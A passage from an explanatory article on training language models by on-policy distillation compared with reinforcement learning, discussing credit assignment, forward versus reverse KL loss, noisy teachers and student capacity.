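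But the model has to find the correction itself. If one bad step ruins a 100-step answer, DAgger's expert would give the right action at that step. The final result shows only that the answer failed, so an update makes all 100 steps less likely, and it takes many answers to work out which step caused the failure. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight answers to a question, there is a 99.2 percent chance that all eight fail. If they do, comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from.

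Thinking Machines Lab measured the difference by training a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then using that model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, though reinforcement learning was still needed to produce the teacher.

Reinforcement learning can also find solutions that no available teacher can produce. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) combines the two kinds of feedback by weighting the teacher's suggestions more heavily when the student's own results indicate that this would help.

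### Why training on its own text helps a student

If training on a model's own outputs helps mainly by reducing the compounding of errors, the gains should appear mostly after mistakes and in long outputs. The search system fits this prediction well, because its gains came after mistakes and only the training situations had changed. The language-model results fit less clearly. Piskorz and colleagues found no overall benefit on short answers and a possible benefit on longer ones. The gains on long math answers were larger, but the loss function had also changed.

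The loss can't be the whole explanation, since Agarwal and colleagues found gains from training on the student's own text even when they used forward KL for both sources of text. But the choice of loss explains why results vary so much between studies. Training on the teacher's text with reverse KL is often a weak baseline, because reverse KL does little to raise the probability of tokens the student rarely writes. A study that compares the two sources using only reverse KL could therefore overstate the value of the student's own text.

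Sriraman and colleagues' theorem shows that a noisy teacher is another reason to prefer the student's text. But *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that wrong final answers alone make little difference. Students learned about as much from problems their teachers had failed in a single attempt as from problems the teachers had solved. One kind of teacher helped even when it had solved none of the training problems, while another that had solved all of them didn't help. A teacher's token probabilities can evidently be useful even when its complete solutions are wrong.

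Limited capacity could also matter, because a student too small to copy its teacher everywhere does better to match it in the situations the student reaches. In the long math answers, on-policy distillation beat fine-tuning by 11 points for the smaller student and by 3 points for the larger one, as expected if capacity matters. However, a smaller student probably also makes more mistakes, so reducing compounding errors would help it more too. Capacity alone also seems insufficient to explain the gains, because the students with 1 billion parameters in the short-answer tests learned equally well from their teachers' text.
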